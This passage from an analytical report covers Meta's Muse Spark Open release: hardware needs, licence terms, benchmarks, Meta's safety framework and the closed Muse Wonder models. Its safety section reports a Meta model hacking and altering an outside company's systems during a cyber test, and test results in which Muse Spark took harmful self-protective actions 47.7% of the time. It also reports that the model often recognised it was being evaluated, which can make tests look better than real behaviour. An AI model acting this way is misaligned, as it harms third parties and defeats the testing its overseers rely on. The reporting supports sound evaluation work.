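The shared base is also evidence that the later Muse Spark versions descend from Avocado. Until October, there was only weak evidence that 1.3 had the same base as its predecessors. The PyTorch post confirms that 1.2 and 1.3 share a base, but it doesn't mention the April model. Meta described the April model as "small and fast by design", which is odd if it had the same base, with twice as many parameters as Llama 4 Maverick. Meta may have been comparing it with the much larger models it was planning, or referring to the 42 billion active parameters, which matter more for speed. Or the April model may have been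 smaller. Muse Spark Open is probably a descendant of Avocado's base, but Meta has not confirmed it.

### Running it on two Mac Studios

Meta says Muse Spark Open is "the first model in its class" that people can run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips. The graphics processor in each computer shares its main memory, so it can use up to 512 GB, compared with 32 GB on the best consumer graphics cards.

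Whether the model fits depends on how many bits each parameter takes.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | One Mac (512 GB) | Two Macs (1,024 GB) | Four Macs (2,048 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 816 GB | no | yes | yes |
| about 4.8 | 493 GB | weights only | yes | yes |

The model's native precision is sixteen bits, so Meta's claim is true only of a compressed version. Meta doesn't say in its post how much it compressed the model. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), published the same day, gives the figures in the last row. Apple used NVFP4, a format that stores most numbers in four bits, and found the model still needed two machines because it also has to store intermediate results.

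Apple measured speed, waiting time and power use, but not the quality of the answers. Compressing Muse Glimmer to about five bits per parameter lowered its average score by no more than a percentage point, and Muse Spark Open may lose as little. Still, Meta's published scores don't necessarily apply to the version on the Macs. They may not apply to some paid services either, since ModelIndex lists Baseten and Nebius as running the model at four bits.

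#### How fast it could be

To write one token, the computer has to read all the active parameters from memory. At 8 bits each, that is 42 GB. An M5 Ultra can read 1,200 GB a second, so a token takes at least 35 milliseconds.

Two Macs can divide the work in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac runs the first half of the model's layers and sends the result to the second, which runs the rest. For a single user, the Macs work in turn, so the second adds only its memory and the limit stays at about 29 tokens a second. In tensor parallelism, the Macs split each layer and read their shares at the same time, which raises the limit to about 57. But they must combine their results layer by layer, so connection delays add up. Apple linked the Macs with Thunderbolt 5 cables and a technique called RDMA, which lets one computer read and write another's memory directly.

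The 4-bit version may not run almost twice as fast as an 8-bit one, because developers often compress only the experts. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer that has them. As with Maverick, solving S + 8E = 42 and S + 256E = 816 gives the sizes. One expert (E) has about 3.1 billion parameters, and the part that every token uses (S) has about 17 billion.

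At 16 bits, those 17 billion parameters take 34 GB. NVFP4 needs about 4.5 bits per number, including its scaling factors, so the other 799 billion take 449 GB. The total is 483 GB, close to the 493 GB that Apple reported, whereas compressing the whole model to NVFP4 would give 459 GB. If Apple did leave the shared part at 16 bits, the computer has to read 34 GB of shared parameters and 14 GB of experts for each token. That total of 48 GB is slightly more than it would read if the whole model were stored at 8 bits.

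The table gives the resulting limits in tokens per second. They count only the time spent reading weights.

| Arrangement | 8 bits throughout | 4-bit experts, the rest at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two Macs working in turn | 29 | 25 |
| Two Macs sharing each layer | 57 | 50 |
| Four Macs sharing each layer | 114 | 100 |

#### How fast it was

Apple's headline result comes from four Macs, twice as many as in Meta's claim. They produced 36.73 tokens a second, according to KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), an article on a Korean site about Apple products. This is a little over a third of the limit in the last row, and communication between the machines probably accounts for much of the difference. KMUG also reports that going from two Macs to four greatly increased the speed and shortened the wait for the first token, so the two-Mac setup that Meta advertised is clearly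 slower.

Apple points out that 36 tokens a second is well above reading speed. That is fast enough for a conversation, but a coding agent writes much that nobody reads. A job with 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code would take four Macs about 45 minutes. Apple measured this speed with only 8,192 tokens of context, and generation slows down as the context grows. An agent working on a large program may need many times that much context.

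Meta also ran the model on two Macs for practical tasks. It used Muse Code to fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an app for the social network Mastodon. It also had the model go through video footage in the editing program DaVinci Resolve, choose the best moments and crop them for phones. Meta did not say how long either job took.

Few people will save money this way. Four Macs handling one request at a time, nonstop for a year, would generate about 1.2 billion tokens. Hosting companies would charge about $4,900 for that output, not counting input. The better reasons to own the machines are privacy and independence from any provider. Fernandez noted that, as of 21 October, Apple had not delivered the 512 GB models and their final price was unknown.

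Most users will therefore rely on data centres. The 4-bit weights would fit on seven of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 cards, while the 16-bit weights would need 21. Meta also published kernels, small programs that carry out individual calculations on these chips, and says they run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as existing ones. The whole system became only 3% faster on an AMD chip. Both figures can be correct, because making a calculation 3.95 times as fast saves only 3% overall if it takes up 4% of the total time.

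### The Muse Model License

Meta had released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but it wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open. The company says this licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The table combines the summaries by Riley and Lambert.

| Use | Terms |
|---|---|
| Research and applications inside a company | free |
| Adapting the model or including it in one's own software | free, with a "Built with" label on products |
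| Selling access to the model, below the revenue threshold | free, with the label |
| Selling access to the model, above the threshold | separate agreement with Meta |
| Military uses and critical infrastructure | forbidden |

The two summaries disagree about the revenue threshold for needing Meta's permission. Riley says it applies to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have had more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months. Lambert says it is $20 million a month across a company's whole business and applies to companies that deploy the model, which could include those that only use it in a product. A hosting company with $100 million a year in revenue would need permission under Riley's reading but not under Lambert's. Riley's version is more likely to be right, because it is more specific about the period and the kind of business and fits better with Meta's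 statement that many developers pay nothing. Riley gives the label as "Built with Muse Spark Open", while Lambert gives it as "Built with Muse".

On either reading, the licence is aimed at different companies from Llama 4's. Llama 4's threshold of 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of very large competitors, while a cloud company with a few hundred customers could exceed the new one. Lambert says other developers of open models have introduced similar rules so they can claim a share of the revenue when someone else sells access to their models. The new licence seems easier on Europeans, since Lambert's list of its restrictions includes nothing like Llama 4's exclusion of developers in the European Union.

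Lambert says the terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from the model, and thinks this makes it legally unclear whether developers can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data for other models. The terms are less generous than Zuckerberg's position in his August essay, where he defended the freedom to distil other companies' models.

The licence does not meet the Open Source Definition. Its ban on military and critical infrastructure uses discriminates against fields of endeavour, which alone disqualifies the licence, and its special treatment of large hosting companies is a second problem. Fernandez notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence. Lambert considers the acceptable use policy alone enough to make the model "extremely not open-source". Meta therefore used the kind of licence that Axios had reported in April for Glimmer but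 not for Muse Spark.

The restrictions may matter less in practice than they seem to. Lambert says almost no one complied with similar labelling rules for Llama and Kimi, and he expects many users to ignore this licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He writes that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. But he considers the complicated terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers, and the factor most likely to hold Muse Spark Open back. A bank's lawyers, for example, probably won't let it ignore a licence that no court has tested, though a small startup can take that risk.

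### How it compares with other open models

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States so far, which was true at the time. On JobBench, a test of agents, Meta reported a score of 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Meta chose the test and ran the comparison, but Lambert, who has no stake in the result, also called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". The American company Reflection announced its first model, Beam, the same week, but Lambert ranked it lower, and Reflection had not yet published its weights.

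The claim applies to October. Later American releases, such as Amazon's Ergo in December, may have overtaken it.

The words "from the United States" matter because several Chinese models were better. 凤凰网, a Chinese news portal, asked in the headline of *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) whether America's best open model would rank only seventh in China. The article gives the scores below from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, except Mistral's, which comes from Lambert.

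| Model | Country | Index score, mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | China | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (weights not yet released) | France | 38 |

Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Step 5 Preview, also scored higher than Muse Spark Open. Artificial Analysis had evidently revised its index since July, when Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

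Meta's own results show that Muse Spark Open is weaker at coding, one of the two things Meta says it built the model for. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3, which scored 85, and also behind GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8. Its best result was on MCP Atlas, where it scored 89.2, higher than any other model Meta listed. This test gives a model an ordinary request that names no tools, and the model has to work out which of 220 tools to use and in what order. Muse Spark 1.1 had already scored 88.1 on the same test in July, so the safety training doesn't seem to have harmed this skill.

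Oduah (2026), in *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition*, reported Meta's claim that the model rivals leading Chinese ones and sometimes outperforms them. The claim is fair for tool use but generous for coding and overall ability. The Chinese models also came out earlier, with Moonshot releasing Kimi K3 on 16 July and Z.ai releasing GLM-5.3 on 18 August.

Even so, Meta had narrowed the gap. Lambert estimated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk by about half. In his view, American open models had been largely irrelevant to users who need the best performance, but were now "behind but relevant".

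On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, in which the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest open model with 46, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest among the models that people could already download. Questions that were private or had hidden answers now made up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Familiarity with public benchmarks may have raised some open models' earlier scores, but the new version also added more long tasks in coding and science, where closed models may be better.

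Muse Spark Open can find users without being the best open model. Lambert has repeatedly found that developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese model comes out first. Demand for open models was also growing quickly, because they had recently become good enough to run agents on open-ended tasks. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, the model he associates with that change, and expected it to be "good enough" for companies that want to control their own AI.

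## How Meta judged open weights safe to release

In April, Axios's sources said Meta wanted to be sure open versions of its new models would not add "new levels of safety risk". Six months later, Meta published the weights of a full-size Muse Spark. Before doing so, it had to judge how much harm the model could do and which safeguards would still work once the model ran on other people's computers.

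### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate software, and watch for users who keep making them. If someone finds a way around the refusals, the company can fix the problem for everyone at once.

Only one of these protections, the refusals, comes with the weights. People who download a model can run it without the screening software, and the developer doesn't see what they ask. They can also train the model further, which can weaken its refusals. If a serious problem turns up after release, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one.

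The cost of running a large model limits this risk somewhat. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, counts computing infrastructure as part of access, because someone has to run the weights before anyone can use them. Muse Spark Open needs a server or a pair of very expensive desktop computers, and retraining a model takes more memory than running it. These requirements would stop most amateurs but not a well-funded group that can rent machines in a data centre. Many ordinary users will reach the model through hosting companies, which can choose to screen requests.

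### Meta's procedure

On 7 April 2026, a day after the Axios report and a day before Muse Spark came out, Meta published the rules it applied to the model, called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework replaced a version from February 2025. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta said the same standards applied to open, paid and closed releases.

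The framework applies only to "frontier" models. A model counts as frontier if its training took at least 10^26 operations, or if it is likely to be about as capable in a risk area as a model Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. Muse Glimmer's training took roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the threshold, so it would count as frontier only if it met the capability criterion.

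Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a small, unskilled group obtaining a chemical weapon. It develops threat scenarios for how each outcome could happen, consulting outside experts where needed, and lists the abilities a model would need to help. It then tests the model before adding safeguards, often using a version trained not to refuse. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk use the results to assign the model one of three risk levels.

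| Risk before safeguards | What the model could do | Rule in 2025 | Rule from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | contribute substantially to one if deployed | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | contribute substantially to one during development, or be essential to one with no way to reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

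The table gives the current descriptions. According to the change log, Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and now asks whether it would contribute substantially. More models should therefore rate as high risk, but that rating no longer carries the instruction "Do not release".

If a model rates as high risk, Meta adds safeguards and tests it again, and may deploy it only if the remaining risk is moderate or lower. Either official can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. In April the chief AI officer was Wang, who also led the lab that had built the model. In his August essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg announced that the company's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them.

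#### Stricter tests for open weights

For a closed model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send it prompts, including jailbreaks written to get around its refusals. For an open model, it must also consider attackers who retrain it. Before releasing weights, Meta is supposed to train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable anyone could make it. Moving a model from closed to open release also requires an updated safety report.

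These rules make a high rating much harder to reduce for an open model. Meta has to show either that the model's refusals survive retraining or that the retrained model would still give an attacker little help, whereas for a closed model it can rely on refusals, screening and monitoring together.

The framework gives example pass marks for refusals. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreak attacks. Meta gives no comparable figure for a model that someone has retrained.

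### Chemical and biological tests

Meta's most serious finding about the April model, Muse Spark, concerned virology. Meta reported that the model scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, well above the baseline for human experts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 41.6%.

Making a weapon takes much more than knowing virology, so Meta and the company Faculty wrote 44 further tasks about the obstacles that would normally stop an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points. The table shows how many tasks had answers that reached that level.

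| Type of obstacle | Muse Spark | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and logistics | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta gave the models no web access or other tools in these tests, so it regards the scores as a lower bound. The scores are also rough, because the experts sometimes disagreed about what would help an attacker in practice and because the open model in the right-hand column graded all the answers, including its own.

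Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, and rated it high risk before safeguards. When Meta then tested the safeguards, Meta AI, the app built on the model, refused 98.0% of the BioTIER prompts, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.2% for Kimi K2.5. It still refused more than 92% under each of five standard attacks on the safeguards. These results were far above the pass marks, and Meta rated the remaining risk moderate.

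The refusals are much weaker evidence about the safety of an open release, because Meta measured them on the complete app, with its extra protections, rather than on the model alone. Meta also left malicious retraining out of its tests because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". The April assessment therefore could not have justified publishing the weights under Meta's own rules.

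If an equally helpful open model was already available, though, releasing Muse Spark's weights might have added little danger. That argument fits the wording Axios reported, which was about new levels of risk, better than it fits the framework. Several of the framework's definitions compare the danger with a world that has no advanced AI, so a rival's open model doesn't excuse Meta from reducing the risk of its own.

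### Cybersecurity tests and a real break-in

The April model was worse at hacking than its competitors. It solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking exercises, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. On CyberGym, another hacking test, it scored 43.5% and Claude scored 66.6%. It solved 70% of isolated challenges but none of the ten that required a complete attack across several machines.

Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, also found that the model could carry out individual techniques but not combine them into a full operation. Irregular concluded that the model did not yet make cyberattacks a noticeably greater threat, according to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate even without safeguards.

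These results were soon out of date, because three months later Muse Spark 1.1 almost matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench. Under the framework, if a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple challenges in ten attempts, Meta must run harder tests and treat the model as high risk until they are complete. The model remains high risk after those tests only if it can do something like break into a realistic corporate network without setting off alarms, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

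On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. An error by its testing partner had given the model internet access it was not supposed to have, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identified the partner as Irregular. Meta did not name the model, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person who said it had changed the company's internal systems.

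One break-in doesn't prove that the model met Meta's definition of high cyber risk, but it makes Irregular's reassuring conclusion from April a poor guide to the later versions. The incident also matters for open release. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned about running unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards, even for tests. Someone who retrained an open model to stop refusing requests would have a model with similarly reduced safeguards, and no testing company would be responsible for containing it.

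Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on the day it disclosed the break-in, and five days later promised to release that version's weights. Aguirre, the critic of Zuckerberg's essay, pointed to such incidents when he asked why Meta thought anyone could control far more capable systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Zuckerberg had argued in the essay that widely available models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. He also proposed giving the government early copies of new models so that it could secure critical systems before the models were released.

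### Loss of control and a model that recognises tests

To assess loss of control, Meta asks whether its tests still predict how a model will behave after release, and whether it can still monitor the model in use. Muse Spark was poor at the skills it would need to defeat the tests or the monitoring. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task alongside its assigned one, it scored 8.8%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Meta rated the risk of loss of control moderate too.

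Muse Spark's behaviour was less reassuring than its lack of skill. The Agentic Misalignment test puts a model in situations where it might act harmfully to protect itself or its goals. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Meta's example limit for this test is 50%, and it applies only to models that have passed certain capability checks. Meta published the limit a day before releasing Muse Spark, so it had probably already seen the model's score. The limit allows harmful actions in half of cases, which isn't demanding when two competitors scored zero. Muse Spark did better on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. It was honest 89.1% of the time, against Meta's example pass mark of 40%.

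These behavioural results depend on the model acting in tests as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which independently tests AI models for deception, reported that Muse Spark recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any model Apollo had observed before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never acts harmfully when it does. If it suspects a test 20% of the time, the evaluators will measure a rate of 8%, which is close enough to be useful. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, they will measure 1% and may conclude that the model is safe.

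Meta responded with its own study, in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of those from Meta's internal ones. Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch, and most of them used published material, which may have been in the model's training data.

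This answer is fairly good for the chemical, biological and hacking tests, where the model almost never mentioned being tested and Meta found little sign of deliberate underperformance. It is weaker for the tests of behaviour, because Meta could count only the suspicions that the model wrote down. Meta also admitted that it could not rule out a model clever enough to make the whole evaluation look credible.

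With a closed model, monitoring can catch some of the problems that tests miss. Meta tracked user activity in its app partly for this reason. It can't catch problems this way when others run the model from downloaded weights.

### The safety case for Muse Spark Open

When Meta released the open model on 15 October, it said it had given the model additional safety post-training because open weights "carry their own considerations". It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". By then Meta was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks, and it said the model had met the framework's thresholds for release.

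The announcement contains no refusal rates or risk ratings. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised that a full evaluation report would be "available soon", so the weights were public before the full report. In April, Meta had also published its safety report late, 20 days after Muse Spark's launch, but it could still have changed or withdrawn the model if an outsider had found a serious mistake in the report. It could not do that in October because the weights were already public.

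The most important result would be how Muse Spark Open performs after someone has trained it to be dangerous, because Meta skipped that test in April. If the new framework keeps the April rules for open weights, Meta must have retrained the model this way and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A high refusal rate from the released model would be much weaker evidence of safety. In the model card, Meta advises anyone deploying the model to add guardrails, which suggests it didn't consider the built-in refusals sufficient for every use.

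The announcement also does not make clear who made the decision. Zuckerberg had promised in August that the independent directors would review whether each release met the criteria, but Meta did not mention a board review when it released the weights.

### Safety or competition

Mike Isaac, a technology reporter, objected that Meta had had no such reservations about Llama and was really protecting its competitive position.

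The first part of Isaac's claim is too strong. In a March 2024 submission to a US government agency, Meta (2024) acknowledged "a risk/reward tradeoff" in any release of AI and said it was "not dogmatic" about open source. Meta adopted its first framework, with the instruction "Do not release" for high-risk models, two months before Llama 4 came out. But Isaac is right about the general attitude. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (Meta, 2024) argued that openness would make AI safer and should become the industry standard, and Meta released its main language models openly from Llama 2 onwards.

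Meta also had a reason to be more careful with Muse Spark than with Llama. Muse Spark scored nearly twice as high as Maverick on virology, and Meta now rated its new model high risk before safeguards. Meta could reasonably hold back Muse Spark for that reason, even though it had published Llama.

The documents show this obstacle to an open release, but not that it was why Meta kept Muse Spark closed. In explaining the launch decision in its April safety report, Meta discusses releasing the model in its app and doesn't consider publishing the weights. PulseAugur's *Meta keeps Muse Spark AI closed due to safety concerns* does give chemical and biological misuse as the reason, but it is an AI-written summary of a single unnamed source. Zuckerberg had also been signalling more caution about open source since the summer of 2025 (as The Decoder reported at the time), well before Meta had test results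 for Muse Spark.

The timing fits Isaac's explanation better. In April Meta withheld the whole model, not just a dangerous part of it. Over the next four months its models became much better at hacking, and one of them broke into a real company. If safety had been the main consideration, Meta would probably have become more reluctant to release open weights. Instead it went from saying it hoped to release them to promising it would, and it made that promise two months before it reported any safety results for the open version.

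Meta's commercial position had changed by October. It had kept version 1.2 closed for 71 days, and for the last six weeks it had been selling a better model, version 1.3. Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that in AI "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", and Meta kept slightly more than that. The licence also requires some large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Meta, which protects Meta's revenue but doesn't stop a terrorist from using the model.

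Still, some of the delay may have been for safety. The additional training took time and may have slightly reduced the model's performance, a loss that a company concerned only with competition would have had no reason to accept. Meta probably treated safety as a condition for releasing the weights, while competition had more influence on which model it opened and when.

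## Muse Wonder and the end of the fruit codenames

Three days before Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, it released two stronger language models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Axios had reported in April that Wang had indicated some of the largest new models would stay proprietary, and these two are the best test of that so far. At least one of them had the codename Watermelon inside Meta.

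### Watermelon in training

The New York Times had mentioned Watermelon in March as a planned later model. On 2 July, Business Insider reported that Wang had told staff more about it at an internal meeting. According to a summary of that story, *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5* (Sunil, 2026), Wang called Watermelon "our next model after Avocado" and said it was still in training. He also said it used "an order of magnitude more compute than Avocado" and had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Business Insider got the quotations from an unnamed person.

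An order of magnitude is a factor of about ten. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 3.2 times as many active parameters, trained on 3.2 times as much text, needs about ten times the computation. Meta could also have made the model only slightly larger and trained it on much more text. Wang's figure therefore suggests a larger model but isn't enough to work out how much larger.

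The comparison with GPT-5.5 is harder to judge. Developers often test unfinished models, so Watermelon could have had scores before its training ended, but Sunil doesn't say which tests Wang meant. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April and had since introduced GPT-5.6, though it limited that release at the Trump administration's request. Even if Wang was right, Meta had caught up only with a model that was more than two months old and no longer OpenAI's best. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg was more cautious at the same meeting.

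### How the two Wonder models differ

Meta released both models on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Zuckerberg called Wonder "our largest and most capable model yet", according to Euronews' *Meta launches new ‘most capable’ AI models* (2026). Taken literally, that would make Wonder larger than Behemoth, the Llama 4 model with about two trillion parameters, but he may have been counting only models Meta had released.

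Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full differ most clearly in who can use them. Developers can build Muse Wonder into their own software through the Meta Model API, or use it in Muse Code, Meta's coding agent. Only Muse Code subscribers can use Muse Wonder Full. Kanchwala reports in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* that it comes with the $50 and $200 monthly plans. Meta had entered the market in July as a discounter, but Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its output price is more than four times that of Muse Spark.

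Full also performs better than Wonder, scoring four points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October. It did best on long coding jobs. On SWE-Marathon, which tests these, it scored 57.5, against 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Both rivals beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks. The name "Full" suggests that Wonder is a reduced version of the same model, but Meta didn't explain in its launch posts how the two are related.

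Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full by running both at several levels of reasoning effort. It scored them on tasks it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it had not. Both models improved on the second group at a similar rate as they reasoned for longer, but Muse Wonder Full did better on that group than a Muse Spark model with the same score on the first group would have. Meta attributes this to "larger, stronger base models".

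That explanation is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it, because Meta may have changed the post-training as well as the base. Meta also chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar. The post does establish that the Wonder models have a different pretraining base from Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark Open has the same base as 1.3, so it is not a weakened version of Watermelon.

### Which one was Watermelon

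Accounts differ on what the codename Watermelon referred to, although they all go back to the same Business Insider story from early November. *嫌不够大气？消息称Meta不再使用水果命名AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and 东方财富网's *Meta将不再用水果来命名AI模型* (2026) both say it was Muse Wonder Full, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta告别AI模型水果代号？* (2026) applies the name to the whole Wonder series.

Business Insider more likely reported the narrower version, since two of the three summaries give it. All three summaries may be right in substance. If Meta trained one large model and made Wonder from it, employees could have used "Watermelon" for the large model, the project or both, much as some reports used "Avocado" for a single model and others for a family.

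### Whether Meta will open them

Meta's announcement for the general public, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, explains who can use the models and doesn't mention releasing their weights. Lambert called them Meta's "closed frontier models". So far Meta has withheld the weights, as Axios's sources said it would for some of its largest models.

It is too early to tell whether Meta will open the Wonder models, which had been out for only 54 days by 5 December. Meta took 71 days to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. The stronger evidence that Wonder may stay closed is that Meta did not promise to open it at launch, whereas it promised to open version 1.2 five days after launching it. In September, Meta had already refused to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

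Constantin also notes that the exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act does not cover frontier models. Meta would therefore gain little under that law by making a model like Wonder open-source. It would also lose some of the income from selling the model at Anthropic's prices, because other companies could offer it for less unless the licence stopped them.

Outsiders might instead get a smaller model that learned from Wonder. Meta says it will use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse, its consumer agent. Meta made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark in a similar way and then published Glimmer's weights, but it hasn't said it will release the new models' weights.

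### The gap between Meta's closed and open models

Artificial Analysis index scores can measure this gap only if both come from the same version of the index. On 2 September Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 at its highest reasoning setting, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Six weeks later Muse Wonder Full, a stronger model, scored 56. The scale had changed in between, and the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September.

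Version 5 followed on 27 October, so the mid-October scores for Meta's models are all from version 4.3. Kanchwala reports 56 for Muse Wonder Full and 52 for Muse Wonder. 凤凰网 reports 39 for Muse Spark Open, as does *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (2026), a blog post by Aleinikov, a software engineer.

The best closed model was therefore 17 points ahead of the best open one, and the closed model that developers could build on was 13 points ahead. The table includes some competitors. Scores can be compared within a column but not between the two columns.

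| Model | Weights | Version 4.3, mid-October | Version 5, from 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | closed | 56 | probably 50 or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder | closed | 52 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 45 | 32 |
| Muse Spark Open | open | 39 | probably 32 or less |
| Muse Ember | closed | not yet tested | 36 |

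In mid-October Meta's closed models were much closer to the lead than its open one. Full was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, while Muse Spark Open was seven points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Chinese model that was the best open one at the time. Muse Spark Open was even further behind Full than it was behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Reasoning effort may account for a little of the 17 points. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark Open at the "xhigh" setting. Muse Ember scores two points lower at "xhigh" than at "max", its higher setting.

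The version 5 figures for two of Meta's models are inferred from the rankings. Artificial Analysis reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, led among models whose weights were already public. Both scored 32, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). Muse Spark Open's weights had been public for 12 days, so if Artificial Analysis included the model, it scored no more than 32. It would then trail Muse Wonder by at least 12 points, close to the 13-point gap on the older version.

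Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. By the same reasoning, Muse Wonder Full can't have scored above 50 if Artificial Analysis had retested it by then. Two weeks earlier, however, Full had beaten Gemini by three points.

Muse Wonder fell behind in the same way, from one point below GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3 to 13 points below on version 5. Meta's models may have been better prepared for public benchmarks than for the new version's private questions, which would cast doubt on Meta's claim that the Wonder models generalise unusually well. But the tasks changed too. FrontierCode 2.0, which now makes up 15% of the index, has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and tests whether the projects' maintainers would accept the model's change. 杨 reports that a single serious fault reduces the score for a task to zero. A model that writes working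 but untidy code would lose a lot of points on such a test.

In October Lambert asked whether Meta now belonged in the first tier of AI developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic, or in the second, with Google and xAI. Meta's results on the older index gave some reason to place it in the first tier, but its results on the newer one put it in the second at best.

### Muse Ember, a cheap model that is also closed

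By 9 November Meta had added a low-cost model, Muse Ember. It scores 36 on version 5 of the index, eight points below Muse Wonder, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The average task costs $0.14 with Ember and $6.95 with Wonder.

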